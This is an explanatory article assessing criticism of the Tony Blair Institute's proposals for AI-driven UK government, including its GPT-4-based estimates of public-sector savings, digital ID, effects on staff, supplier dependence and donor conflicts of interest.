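# Criticism of Tony Blair's vision of AI-driven government

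## What does Tony Blair want AI to do in government?

Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, believes that governments should reorganise themselves around artificial intelligence (AI), which he expects to make public services cheaper and better. He argues for this mostly through the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consultancy he founded in 2016. Academics, civil-society groups, trade unions and people who work on AI safety have objected. Some criticise Blair or TBI by name. Others criticise AI in the public sector generally, and their objections apply to TBI's plans only where those plans have the features they worry about.

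TBI wants governments to use several kinds of AI model, which are computer programs that have learned patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce things such as letters or forecasts. Some models would talk to citizens and take over officials' routine work, while others would search public records for early signs of trouble.

TBI is a not-for-profit company owned by Blair. It has about 1,000 staff and by 2024 was working with governments in more than 45 countries. It places teams of advisers inside governments and also publishes policy papers, so it can recommend in public the kind of reform it advises on in private. Its advisers are known for the "delivery unit", a small team at the centre of government that tracks progress on the leader's priorities. Blair had one as prime minister, and the institute has carried the idea that reform needs a strong centre into its work on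 AI. Its income comes from government contracts and philanthropy, some of it technology money.

### The case for rebuilding

*Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (January 2026) sets out the Tony Blair Institute's reasoning at length, starting with queues for public services. England had 7.39 million open referrals for planned hospital treatment, up from 4.6 million before the pandemic. The Crown Court in England and Wales had 76,957 outstanding criminal cases, roughly double the number in 2018. About 827,000 people were waiting for a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, up from 317,000 in April 2019. Spending has also risen. Between 2019 and 2024, the inputs to public services (staff, equipment and so on) rose by almost 25 per cent, while their output rose by 14 per cent.

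These numbers are good evidence of a decline since the pandemic. For the National Health Service (NHS), TBI goes back a little further: resources have grown by 44 per cent since 2013–14 and activity by 35 per cent. But about a decade of data is weak support for TBI's claim that the design of public services has been wearing out since the middle of the last century. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If inputs rise by a quarter and output by 14 per cent, each unit of input yields about 9 per cent less than it did, yet TBI puts overall public-sector productivity only 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. Different measures or dates may explain the gap. Productivity has clearly fallen, but it's hard to tell from these figures how far.

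TBI blames the decline on what it calls the operating model, the way government pays for, organises and delivers services, and says "the problem is not one of funding". The post-war state aimed to give everyone access to a school and a doctor. With the tools of the time, that meant hiring very large workforces, designing services for an average citizen, and stepping in only once something had visibly gone wrong. Because records were on paper and arrived late, central government could control a big system only by taking more of the decisions itself.

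The economic argument behind this diagnosis is Baumol's cost disease. A nurse can treat only one patient at a time, so a nurse's output barely grows from one decade to the next. But the nurse's pay has to keep up with pay in industries where output does grow, or the hospital will lose its staff. The hospital therefore spends more and more to treat about the same number of patients. Because taxes are close to their post-war peak as a share of the economy, TBI concludes that the government can't keep responding by hiring more staff.

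Blair presents AI as a way to add capacity to government without adding people. He had already made this claim in 2024 with Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, an AI company. In a joint foreword quoted in the Tony Blair Institute's press release *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), they described many of government's daily tasks as "repeatable processes carried out on a mass scale" and argued that AI could do almost all of these better, faster and more cheaply. If they are right, adding software to existing services would waste most of the opportunity, and a government should replace its operating model.

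The proposed cure does not fit the diagnosis well. The nurse in Baumol's example is expensive because care takes a person's time, and software that handles forms changes that only by giving back the hours the forms now take. So a lot depends on how much of the public workforce's day is repeatable work, and on whether managers can turn the freed hours into more treatment or lower spending. On the first point, *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, published by the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) in July 2024, estimates that AI could save around one-fifth of the workforce's time. The second is a matter of management and politics, and TBI leaves it to the government to choose whether to "bank" the time by employing fewer people.

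### From three tools to a new kind of state

The programme has grown a good deal since its first version. TBI and Faculty set that out in May 2024, about six weeks before the general election that brought Labour to power, in the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), which has the subtitle *A New Model to Transform the State*. Alexander Iosad and Tom Westgarth of TBI wrote it with David Railton of Faculty, and they asked the next government for a hundred-day plan to prepare the way for three applications:

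- A Digital Public Assistant for every citizen, which would recommend services that the person is eligible for, simplify applications and payments, and feed what citizens tell it back to the government.
- A Multidisciplinary AI Support Team for civil servants, to take repetitive administration off their hands.
- A National Policy Twin, a simulation on which officials could run complex policies to see the long-term results. TBI expects it to cut planning from months to days.

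A minister could support any one of these without the other two. The assistant, for instance, might be useful even in a government that changed nothing else. Blair and Warner described investment in AI as "for the most part" low-risk and high-reward.

By January 2026 TBI was asking for much more. Lord Reid and Lord Blunkett, who both served in Blair's cabinet, wrote the foreword to that month's paper and placed it in a line of reforms that runs from Clement Attlee's universal postwar services through Margaret Thatcher's market discipline to Blair's use of choice and competition to raise standards. They think data and AI can now do what competition did then. In its press release, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) said Britain had lacked a unifying theory of reform since the financial crisis and offered this as one.

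The design has three layers. The lowest is a universal digital ID, a government-issued electronic proof of identity that people can use across services. TBI wants it to link every citizen to their entitlements and give them control over the data the state holds on them. The second layer would be shared platforms, such as a national health platform developed from the existing NHS App and a similar one for schools. The top layer, which TBI calls "system intelligence", would analyse data from millions of interactions as they happen and show where someone should step in.

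In an opinion piece for The Independent that month, *There's one thing that could improve all public services*, TBI's policy director gave an example of the problem this is meant to solve. A person with an emerging mental health condition might see a doctor, drop out of school or work, and end up claiming benefits. A different department handles each of those contacts, and the health service could hit its waiting-time targets and still fail that person. In the January design, digital ID would link the person's separate records, software would recognise the pattern, and help could come before the crisis. The case is attractive, but joining the records, which is necessary to see the pattern, also creates the privacy worry.

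TBI would also change how ministers manage services. They would "signal and steer" by watching live data, setting thresholds and intervening when a service crosses one, rather than sending in inspectors after the event. Money would move from fixed institutional budgets to tools and interventions that had been shown to work. TBI says this would free services from rigid command and let nurses and teachers use better information and more of their own judgement. That may be so, but a hospital manager whose funding depended on live performance data could feel more closely controlled than before, depending largely on who set the thresholds.

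### The AI-enabled state

*Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State*, the most recent of the main papers, keeps returning to that question of who is in charge. TBI released it on 21 September 2026. By an "AI-enabled state", TBI means a government that has reorganised itself around AI, shared data and digital identity, under direction from its centre. Under its plan, a government should prepare its institutions, build the digital foundations and then deliver. TBI's website sums up the paper as a call for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state".

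The centre here means the offices around the prime minister or president and the bodies that set rules and budgets for the rest of government. TBI states that greater centralisation is not the aim. That seems hard to reconcile with a stronger centre, and even harder with the January paper, which lists centralised decision-making among the faults of the old model. The most natural reading is that the centre would control the shared systems, and local staff could use them to decide more for themselves. Only the centre has the authority to insist on one digital ID instead of twelve, and to make departments keep their data in forms that other departments can read. But this control also gives the centre power, because it will find it easier to overrule a council or a hospital if it can see every service in real time than if it waits a year for the statistics, whatever it intended when it built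 the system.

Blair's own case for urgency was broader. In *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM, Koopman (2026) reported that Blair told leaders to stop asking whether AI is good or bad because "it is simply the thing", the technology that defines the age. He warned that countries that failed to absorb earlier technologies of this size had fallen behind, and that their disadvantage had compounded. Alongside this message, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) called for much more independent testing of AI. It had already conceded in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) that public trust in government is low.

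Blair has good reason to call AI important. But a government could agree that it is the defining technology of the age and still prefer to buy good tools department by department, spend first on better data, or leave out digital ID. The historical warning is a reason to act, but it doesn't particularly support TBI's three layers over another scheme.

### Who is listening?

TBI's proposals matter more than those of an ordinary think tank because it has close ties to ministers. Five days after the July 2024 election, Blair told his institute's annual conference that there was "only one game changer", the technological revolution. Clarke (2024), writing for Politico, described a close group of Blairite ministers who were carrying his vision into government. The following year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, appeared with Blair at London Tech Week to discuss how governments should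 embrace the technological revolution. TBI promotes the conversation on the page for its wider programme, *The Reimagined State*.

The clearest sign of access came in February 2026, when James Murray, who oversaw public spending as chief secretary to the Treasury, called in a group from outside government to advise on using AI across the public sector. Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* named three people understood to have been at the first meeting: Laura Gilbert, TBI's senior director of AI; Paul Maltby, director of public services at Faculty; and Nicola Hodson, who chairs IBM in the UK and Ireland. Maltby also contributed to the 2024 paper, in which TBI and Faculty proposed a state run on AI.

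Murray wanted "hard truths" from the group, and advice on where the government should put its money. The Treasury planned to use the work in its search for efficiencies before the next spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, had said a month earlier that she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7 group of rich democracies. The campaigner Donald Campbell saw a potential conflict of interest that was "blindingly obvious to everyone else", according to Briefly's *Treasury calls in Blair thinktank to advise on using AI*, a summary of The Guardian's report. IBM and Faculty have a clear conflict, since both sell AI services. TBI's interest is less direct, but it had spent two years arguing for the policy the Treasury was now asking it about, so it is unlikely to offer hard truths about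 whether that policy is good.

Attending a meeting does not mean controlling its outcome, however, and the prime minister has changed since. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer, looks a less natural ally. When Blair published an essay on Labour's future in May 2026, Burnham complained that it ignored inequality. Burnham's plan for office, set out in June, made cooperation within local areas the country's new "operating principle", as Johnstone reported in *Andy Burnham sets out plan for ‘more streamlined state’*. That sounds like the opposite of a stronger centre, although Burnham also wanted a new "nerve centre", Number 10 North. TBI organised 21 events at the Labour conference in September, the Financial Times reported. On *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, a podcast from the Institute for Government, an independent think tank, Alex Hern of The Economist and the hosts discussed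 what the prime minister could do to prepare for the next AI shock. All this shows that TBI is still close to the governing party at a time when the government's own approach to AI looks unsettled, but not that Burnham has adopted TBI's blueprint.

Critics raise four objections. Academics and other specialists who have examined the savings figures think the evidence for them is weak. Academics and trade unionists often accuse TBI of techno-solutionism, that is, of treating social and political problems as fixable by technology when technology did not cause them. Civil-society groups fear that digital ID and joined-up records would widen surveillance. People concerned with AI safety think TBI puts adoption ahead of safety.

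## Do the institute's savings figures hold up?

The Tony Blair Institute published its two best-known savings estimates seven weeks apart in 2024. In May it advertised savings of up to £200 billion over five years. In July, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* put the long-run saving at £37 billion a year. The July paper drew most of the criticism because it relied on GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, for most of the estimating.

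### How TBI estimated the time AI could save

The July paper starts from 19,281 tasks in O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations as lists of tasks. TBI's researchers wanted to know whether AI could do each task and how much time that would save. They decided that relying on experts for so many judgements would make the analysis "intractable", so they used GPT-4 instead.

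GPT-4 did poorly when they asked it outright whether AI could do certain sample tasks, so they chose several features that they thought decided the question and had it sort every task by those. This gave an initial assessment of whether AI was likely to manage each task, which they included in a new prompt. GPT-4 then named a type of AI tool for the task, estimated the time it would save and assessed whether it would be worth the cost. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) and computer scientist Dallas Card's critique, *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, both quote the paper on these steps. The estimated time savings were small for ambulance staff and probation officers and large for secretaries and administrators, which is at least a plausible ranking.

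*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an OpenAI study that TBI knew of, used both human labellers and GPT-4 to judge O*NET tasks, so readers could see how closely the two agreed. TBI used only the model for its 19,281 verdicts.

### From a fifth of the day to £37 billion

TBI concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks, and that this would save a fifth of workers' time. People have mixed up the two numbers. Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that Blair gave the BBC the 20 per cent figure for the whole public sector, and used 40 per cent only for tasks at the Department for Work and Pensions. But in a Bloomberg column reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024), Parmy Olson wrote that Blair claimed AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work, which is much more than TBI concluded.

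TBI's savings figure is based on the staff time it expects AI to save. The UK spent £240 billion on public-sector pay in 2022–23, so each percentage point of staff time is worth about £2.4 billion, and a fifth is worth £48 billion. TBI counted less than that because it assumed that 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers, would keep their jobs and do less unpaid overtime. That lowers the saving to about a sixth of the wage bill, or £41 billion a year by TBI's estimate. Running the technology would cost about £4 billion a year, leaving a net saving of £37 billion.

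To save that money, the government would have to employ about a million fewer people. Dunton reports that the paper puts the cut at 1.15 million jobs over two decades, with about £24 billion in redundancy payments. TBI describes the cut as a sixth of the workforce, but it exempts 2.3 million of the nearly 6 million workers. The cut would therefore eliminate more than one in four of the other 3.7 million jobs.

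On the other hand, the saving could be large even if the estimate is badly wrong. Saving less than 2% of staff time would cover the £4 billion of running costs. If AI can save only half the time GPT-4 estimated, the government would still be about £16 billion a year better off in the long run, provided it could turn the time into money.

TBI's figure for the next few years is also fairly modest. The institute expects net savings of £10 billion a year by the end of this Parliament, about 4 per cent of the wage bill. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, the government plans "savings and efficiencies" of at least 5 per cent in every department by 2028–29, though the two percentages apply to different budgets and AI would be only one source of the government's savings.

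### Why £200 billion became £15 billion

The July paper projects a cumulative saving of only £15 billion after five years. The May paper's £200 billion also covers five years, but the two figures differ in almost every other respect.

| | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A third of tasks, from government analysis | A fifth of staff time, from GPT-4 |
| Pay bill | £176 billion, without local government | £240 billion |
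| Yearly gain once AI is fully in use | £58 billion | £41 billion |
| Gain over the first five years | £200 billion | About £34 billion |
| Cost over the first five years | £9 billion | About £19 billion |
| Left after costs | About £190 billion | £15 billion |

The five-year gain and cost for July follow from TBI's statement that benefits would be 1.8 times costs.

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) based the estimate in its May paper on a conclusion by the Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, that AI could take over about a third of tasks. TBI took a third of the pay bill, which came to £58 billion a year, then phased in the saving between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted it for inflation. This calculation works only if AI does the whole of each task and those tasks take up a third of paid time. TBI was more careful in its July paper, where it estimated that AI would partly automate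 40 per cent of tasks and save 20 per cent of time.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how quickly the savings would arrive. Five years at the full £58 billion would come to £290 billion. The May total for the government's first five years is about two-thirds of that, and the July total is about one-sixth. By July, TBI was pointing out that government IT projects typically take nearly four years and that putting AI across the whole public sector would be harder. It allowed two parliamentary terms for this, a timescale it still called ambitious.

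TBI also wrongly described £40 billion a year as the gain after costs in May, when its own total of £199.7 billion is before costs. This matters less than the similarity between May's £40 billion a year and July's £37 billion, which can make the two studies seem to confirm each other. May's figure is an average for 2025 to 2029, but TBI doesn't expect to reach July's figure for a decade or so. If the July paper is even roughly right, the £200 billion estimate is wrong, and TBI's own later work is better evidence against it than anything TBI's critics wrote.

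### Can a language model supply the evidence?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the exercise absurd. She told the news site 404 Media that TBI had prompted GPT-4 in two different ways as though that would make the answers reliable, but "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis". Michael Veale, who studies technology law at University College London, objected that nobody had validated the method.

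In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute treats a language model's answers as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd" because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This is a weak defence. A crowd's average is often good because its members make different mistakes, which cancel out, but one model asked 19,281 times may repeat the same mistake. Card adds that GPT-4 learned to predict the next word of a text, which is not the same as weighing up the information behind it.

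The institute gave a better answer after the criticism appeared. It told PC Gamer that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". Its researchers had written a rubric, a set of rules for deciding what AI could do, and refined it on about 200 tasks while checking GPT-4's output against expert assessments and published experiments. Only then did they apply it to the whole database, and they ran further checks on the results. TBI also added an appendix on its method. (Its statement says that it "trained a version of ChatGPT", but what it describes is giving the model written instructions, which leaves the model itself unchanged.)

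This answers the simplest form of Bender's objection. If GPT-4's answers agree with experts and experiments on a fair sample of tasks, they are evidence of a kind, however the model produced them. But the sample of two hundred tasks is only about 1 per cent of the total, and TBI used it to improve the rubric. If researchers adjust a rule until it gets certain cases right, its success on those cases is a poor guide to how it will do on others, which is why they normally hold some cases back for a final test.

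One of the later checks compared TBI's estimates for two professions with the findings of an empirical study. TBI's method gave a time saving of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project managers, "very close" to what the study had found. This gives the method some support, but both are office jobs, the kind researchers have studied most, so it is little evidence that the method works for prison officers or care workers. Veale's complaint was therefore too strong if it meant that TBI had checked nothing, but most of the estimate is still untested.

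### Tasks out of context

Card's most interesting objection applies to human experts too. He doubts that a panel of them would have produced a respectable number, though most of the mockery rested on that assumption. Some O*NET tasks are easy to judge, such as fitting new tumblers into a lock, which software plainly cannot do by itself. Others are harder, such as compiling and analysing data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. People almost certainly use some sort of AI for that already, and better tools would change what the task involves, so it's hard to say what "AI could do this" would mean.

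Veale also argued that tasks depend on one another. A benefits caseworker who writes a decision letter rereads the file while writing, and may spot a mistake. If software drafts the letter, someone still has to reread the file, or the mistake stays in. TBI's reply does not address this, because checking GPT-4 against experts doesn't help if the experts saw the same isolated task.

Olson also pointed out in her column that O*NET's job descriptions are vague and based on American jobs. TBI used Britain's Labour Force Survey in its calculations too, but its information about what each worker does is still American. That probably matters little for a payroll clerk and more for a manager in the NHS, with its layers of trusts and administration. She also warned that errors build up, because GPT-4 had to take several steps to reach each answer. If it took four steps and got each one right nine times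 in ten, it would get all four right only about two times in three. Some of those errors would cancel out in a national total, but nobody knows how many.

Card wanted enough detail for other people to repeat the work, and ideally the intermediate data as well. An appendix helps with repeating the work, and the intermediate data would let anyone who doubted the total look up GPT-4's assessments of a job they knew.

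Blair had conceded some of this before the critics responded. When he presented the findings at his institute's conference, he said that "there is no definitive precision in these types of predictive figures", and the Tony Blair Institute also admitted "an element of speculation". A range would have been the natural way to express that uncertainty, but the headlines gave single numbers. Each percentage point of staff time saved is valued at £2.4 billion a year, so the difference between saving 10 per cent and 20 per cent is £24 billion a year.

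TBI used the same method, with O*NET and GPT-4, in a later study of the whole labour market, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*. That study, *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, estimated that AI could save almost a quarter of working time in private companies.

### What later studies found

The reliance on American data, at least, was avoidable. In February 2024 the Office for National Statistics had public-sector workers in Great Britain record their activities over 24 hours in an online diary, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*. *Mapping the Potential*, an Alan Turing Institute report (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), used those diaries to estimate that generative AI could support 41 per cent of the working day. *Report Finds Generative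 AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) gives 49 per cent for education and 33 per cent for health.

The Turing estimate loosely supports TBI's 40 per cent, since both suggest that AI could help with a large part of public-sector work. But the Turing estimate measures task exposure, the share of work that AI could perform or speed up, rather than the time saved. A teacher who gets AI's help with an hour of lesson planning might save ten minutes or fifty. TBI relied on GPT-4 to get from 40 per cent of tasks to 20 per cent of time, and the Turing estimate can't confirm that step. The UK government's press release obscured the distinction by changing 41 per cent of time into "up to 41% of tasks" and promising significant time savings.

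The largest source of evidence on time saved in real offices is the civil service's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for everyday office work. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 government employees who used Copilot for the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* equates to about two weeks a year. That is about 6 per cent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, while TBI's figure of a fifth would be nearly 90 minutes.

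Later evaluations were less favourable. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that the Department for Work and Pensions put the saving at 19 minutes a day in a six-month trial with 3,549 staff, mostly in central office roles. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent of them to volunteers, who were probably keener on the software than their colleagues. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Evaluation* still found only small time savings, mostly on written work, and some jobs, such as scheduling, took longer. It found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. But the evaluation had no proper measure of what the same staff would have done without Copilot, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

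None of this refutes TBI's estimate, which covers every useful kind of AI, including specialised software and robots. Copilot was a single general-purpose assistant, and many of its users in 2024 were new to it. The trials show how far the civil service was from saving a fifth of the day when TBI published its figure.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, made a cleaner comparison in a randomised experiment, reported in *AI and the future of work*. It recruited 500 people online and gave some of them a language model released in early 2025. It set four tasks, based on activities that O*NET lists as common to many occupations. The people with AI scored 25 per cent higher for quality, but there was no statistically significant difference in the time they took. Results varied a lot by task. AI cut the time needed to interpret information for others by 42 per cent, but made no significant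 difference to planning and prioritising work.

That does not prove that AI saves no time. People with AI also scored 61 per cent more points per minute. Together with the rise in quality, this suggests that they were around a fifth faster on average, though with so few participants the difference in speed could be due to chance. If much of the benefit of AI is better work, TBI's method will miss it because it counts only hours, but better work does not reduce the wage bill.

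### Minutes and money

A cashable saving is one that lowers spending. If six people in a benefits office each save a sixth of their day, they free the equivalent of one full-time job, but the office still pays six salaries until a manager moves all the remaining work onto five people. That may be easy in a big processing centre. A village school with one administrator can't cut that person's hours by a sixth without changing the contract, and may prefer to use the time for other work, such as answering the phone.

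Staff also use the time for other things. Some Copilot users at the business department spent it on tasks they took on only because they had the software. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes research on social workers by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies data and AI. The social workers thought automatic transcription could leave them more time for the people they help, while some managers implied that they might use it to raise caseloads. Heavier caseloads could shorten queues, which the public would value, or lead more social workers to leave, but neither would return money to the Treasury.

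Parker was introducing a briefing, also called *Measuring up*, in which Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies examined the evidence on public-sector productivity and AI. She says the briefing does not single out particular studies, but the weaknesses she lists include research that breaks jobs into tasks and relies on AI to judge them, often without asking the workers, which is a fair description of what TBI did. She is just as critical of surveys in which people estimate their own time savings, because people are very bad at this, so the 26-minute figure also deserves some suspicion. Markson (2026) reported in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the briefing also faults many savings estimates for leaving out the lifetime cost of the technology. TBI's July paper does better on this point, since it allows for data systems, training, redundancy and running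 costs.

AI models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so its 2024 list of tasks that AI could do is probably too short. TBI expected this and included a scenario in which AI saves another 1 per cent of staff time every year, which would raise the net saving from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent of national income by 2050. Doubts about GPT-4 as a judge also matter less now, because TBI could repeat the exercise with a better model. But the new answers would still be based on the same short descriptions of American jobs, and someone would still have to check them against real workplaces.

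How much the government could save also depends on more than the models' capabilities. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* says the effects on work depend on adoption, how workers adapt and policy, as well as on what the models can do. To measure the savings, a department would need to record what an office spends and how many cases it closes before introducing the software, and again a couple of years later. Parker notes that researchers rarely go back after a pilot has ended.

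## Would the plans repair public services, and at what cost to staff and privacy?

Critics who accuse TBI of techno-solutionism think public services are failing because they lack money, staff, reliable records and working computers, so AI treats a symptom without fixing the causes. For example, a hospital with too few scanners would still have too few even if AI saved every hour that TBI predicts.

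The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* (2024), an essay published two weeks after Labour's election victory, makes much of this argument without naming TBI. The institute blamed the "doom loop" of struggling services on an ageing population, the after-effects of the pandemic, economic turbulence, and an austerity programme that cut spending more steeply than in most comparable European countries. TBI, by contrast, blames the way government organises services and denies that funding is the problem.

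TBI's best evidence is that spending on inputs has risen much faster than output since 2019. But this doesn't show that services had enough funding in 2019. If a hospital has put off repairs for years, a bigger budget may go on wages while broken equipment holds everyone up, and output per pound will fall. TBI's productivity figures are about as consistent with this explanation as with TBI's own.

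In her newsletter edition *I'm looking for a man in AI, trust fund, 6 foot* (2024), the technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt described a similar gap at TBI's July 2024 conference. Blair talked about an entirely new infrastructure for the NHS, but she heard nothing about where the money or skills would come from. Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, talked about needing more MRI scanners. When Blair asked Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, why a government wouldn't want all its data in the cloud for a language model to analyse, Hassabis avoided the question. Coldicutt thought he had in mind the security risks and the huge job of cleaning the data first.

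TBI recognises that the government's data and technical capability need work. Alexander Iosad, its director of government innovation, gave evidence to MPs in November 2025, which appears in the Home Affairs Committee's *Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification* (2025). At the same hearing, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said that departments didn't even know how many outdated systems they had. Iosad later agreed with her that the government lacked the technical capability it needed, and said that getting its datasets to work together should be a top priority. TBI's plans also provide for data systems, training and institutional reform, so it is unfair to accuse TBI of thinking that software alone will be enough.

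The remaining disagreement is about what to do first. Iosad hoped, "possibly against hope", that a high-profile programme such as digital ID would make ministers pay attention to the dull work on old records. The critics would start with the records. Edgar Whitley, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, gave the committee the example of the pensions dashboard, which is supposed to show people all their pensions. The dashboard, which has repeatedly run late, has to search some very old records, including incorrect data on tapes that take 24 hours to check.

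Experience so far supports the critics. GOV.UK Verify, an earlier government identity system, missed all its original performance targets, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Digital ID*. Starmer's digital ID scheme drew attention mostly for the dispute over whether the ID should be compulsory, and his successor dropped the scheme within a year.

The charge of techno-solutionism is weaker where paperwork is the problem. Automatic transcription addresses that problem directly, and some social workers hope it will leave them more time for the people they help, though it can't find a foster home for a child. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests asking whether any such tool works, whether it works well enough for everyone, and whether it works as well on the street or in the classroom as in a test. A transcription tool might work for most people but not well enough for those with strong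 accents, if it mishears them.

Some of the most direct evidence for the critics' charge of techno-solutionism comes from people who worked for TBI. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025), a New Statesman investigation, drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who worked on vaccine delivery in Africa, said that senior colleagues dismissed his worries about cybersecurity and unreliable electricity. He thought TBI was pushing "fancy projects like using drones and AI" on countries that were struggling with hunger and mass unemployment. Two employees recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft report. These are the memories of a few people, and Akuagwuagwu's concern Africa rather than Britain.

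### What would change for staff?

The full saving that TBI expects would require about a million fewer public employees. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation that includes most large British unions, has proposed new rights and safeguards for workers through its AI Bill Project. The project covers AI across the whole economy and aims for responsible use of the technology rather than a ban.

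*Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026), an article for the political journal Renewal, cites the TUC's project as one way to protect the people most exposed to these changes. Eleanor Shearer used to work for TBI, and Matt Davies works for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They want the government to strengthen data protection and workers' rights while it promotes AI, and unions to help manage the changes. They mention TBI only to recall that its savings claim was ridiculed, and they conflate its two 2024 estimates.

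They expect AI to split jobs into smaller pieces and move control upwards, rather than eliminate jobs in one wave. People would still make the important decisions, but in places where the staff affected can't easily see or challenge them. In a benefits office, for example, software might choose each caseworker's next file and set the time allowed for it. The caseworker would keep the job but lose much of their discretion.

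TBI promises the opposite, and the same software could produce either outcome. Coldicutt suspected that TBI leaned towards control, and described its vision of the digital state as "centralisation and management grip". TBI's plans include money for redundancy payments, which would compensate staff who leave but give those who stay no say over how managers use the software. Rights like those the TUC proposes would matter most for the staff who stay.

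### Dependence on suppliers

The critics also worry that the government would come to depend on the companies that sell it AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that suppliers know far more than officials about how their products work and how safe they are, which leaves officials relying heavily on sales pitches. Shearer and Davies add that a handful of companies control the computing power behind the most advanced models, so even a British start-up may depend on one of them.

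Once a department has moved its records onto one company's system and trained its staff to use it, switching means paying for much of that work again, so the supplier can raise its prices. Rwanda, where TBI has worked for more than 15 years, ran into this problem with Oracle, the American database and cloud company. In 2021 Rwanda advertised for a cheaper replacement, complaining of the "very high cost for support and licensing". A former TBI employee told Geoghegan and Bulman that advising governments to use Oracle's cloud risked trapping them in services that were free at first.

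Suppliers can also oversell their products. Shearer and Davies give the example of Babylon Health, which told the NHS that it could save a lot of money because many patients would use its chatbot instead of seeing a GP. The NHS never made those savings, and the company collapsed.

To reduce the risk, Shearer and Davies would make companies that use public data or computing give something back, such as an ownership stake or open-source models. Whitley wants enough expertise inside government for officials to know what they are buying. Iosad told MPs that the government should publish more of its code, so TBI accepts part of the remedy. But Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the New Statesman that TBI was not calling for the NHS to build its own capacity, and summed up its advice as "let's outsource to our buddies".

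### Larry Ellison's money

Neff's remark is persuasive because TBI's biggest known donor, Larry Ellison, founded Oracle, which earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and September 2025. Since 2021, Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI, whose turnover in 2023 was $145 million.

In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison at a conference in Dubai and asked him what governments should do about AI. Ellison said a country should first "unify all of their data" so that an AI model could use it. He said the NHS's data, for example, was too fragmented. Two weeks later TBI published a paper on a National Data Library, a plan to make public data easier to use, in which it called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

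A company that sells databases stands to gain when governments combine their data, and its founder funds TBI, which urges them to do so. This is a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone at TBI has acted on it. TBI's chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, has said there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". Ring-fencing restricts how TBI can spend the money, but TBI would still have a reason to keep the donor happy.

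It is harder to show that the money changed TBI's advice. The similar wording in Dubai and in the paper is weak evidence, since many people with no link to Oracle say the same about government data. Blair's views also predate the donations. His government proposed biometric identity cards backed by a national database and legislated for them in 2006, according to Biometric Update's *All sides in UK digital ID debate firmly entrenched*.

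The former employees' accounts are stronger evidence. They describe joint retreats with Oracle, and one former employee said that the meetings felt as if everyone worked for the same organisation. Another said that officials in Kenya had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". TBI says that it and Oracle are separate entities, that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" and that it promotes no other technology company either. Yet in an August 2024 paper on the NHS, TBI favoured basing new digital patient records on software that Oracle already ran, and called using a system from Palantir, a rival, "a controversial option". There may have been sound technical grounds for that preference, but it is hard to reconcile with TBI's claim to promote no supplier.

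The money has also paid for a large organisation that ministers listen to. In May 2024 TBI recommended a single point of access to NHS data, hosted outside the NHS but under government control. Its health policy director later joined a government working group on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan, and the plan included both the single access point and the outside host. The host was to be Wellcome, a medical research charity, so the plan did not give Oracle the data.

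TBI staff have worked inside government too. Tom Westgarth, who co-wrote its May 2024 paper, helped prepare the government's AI action plan while TBI paid his salary. Shone (2026) reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that TBI hired the official who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to do the same job.

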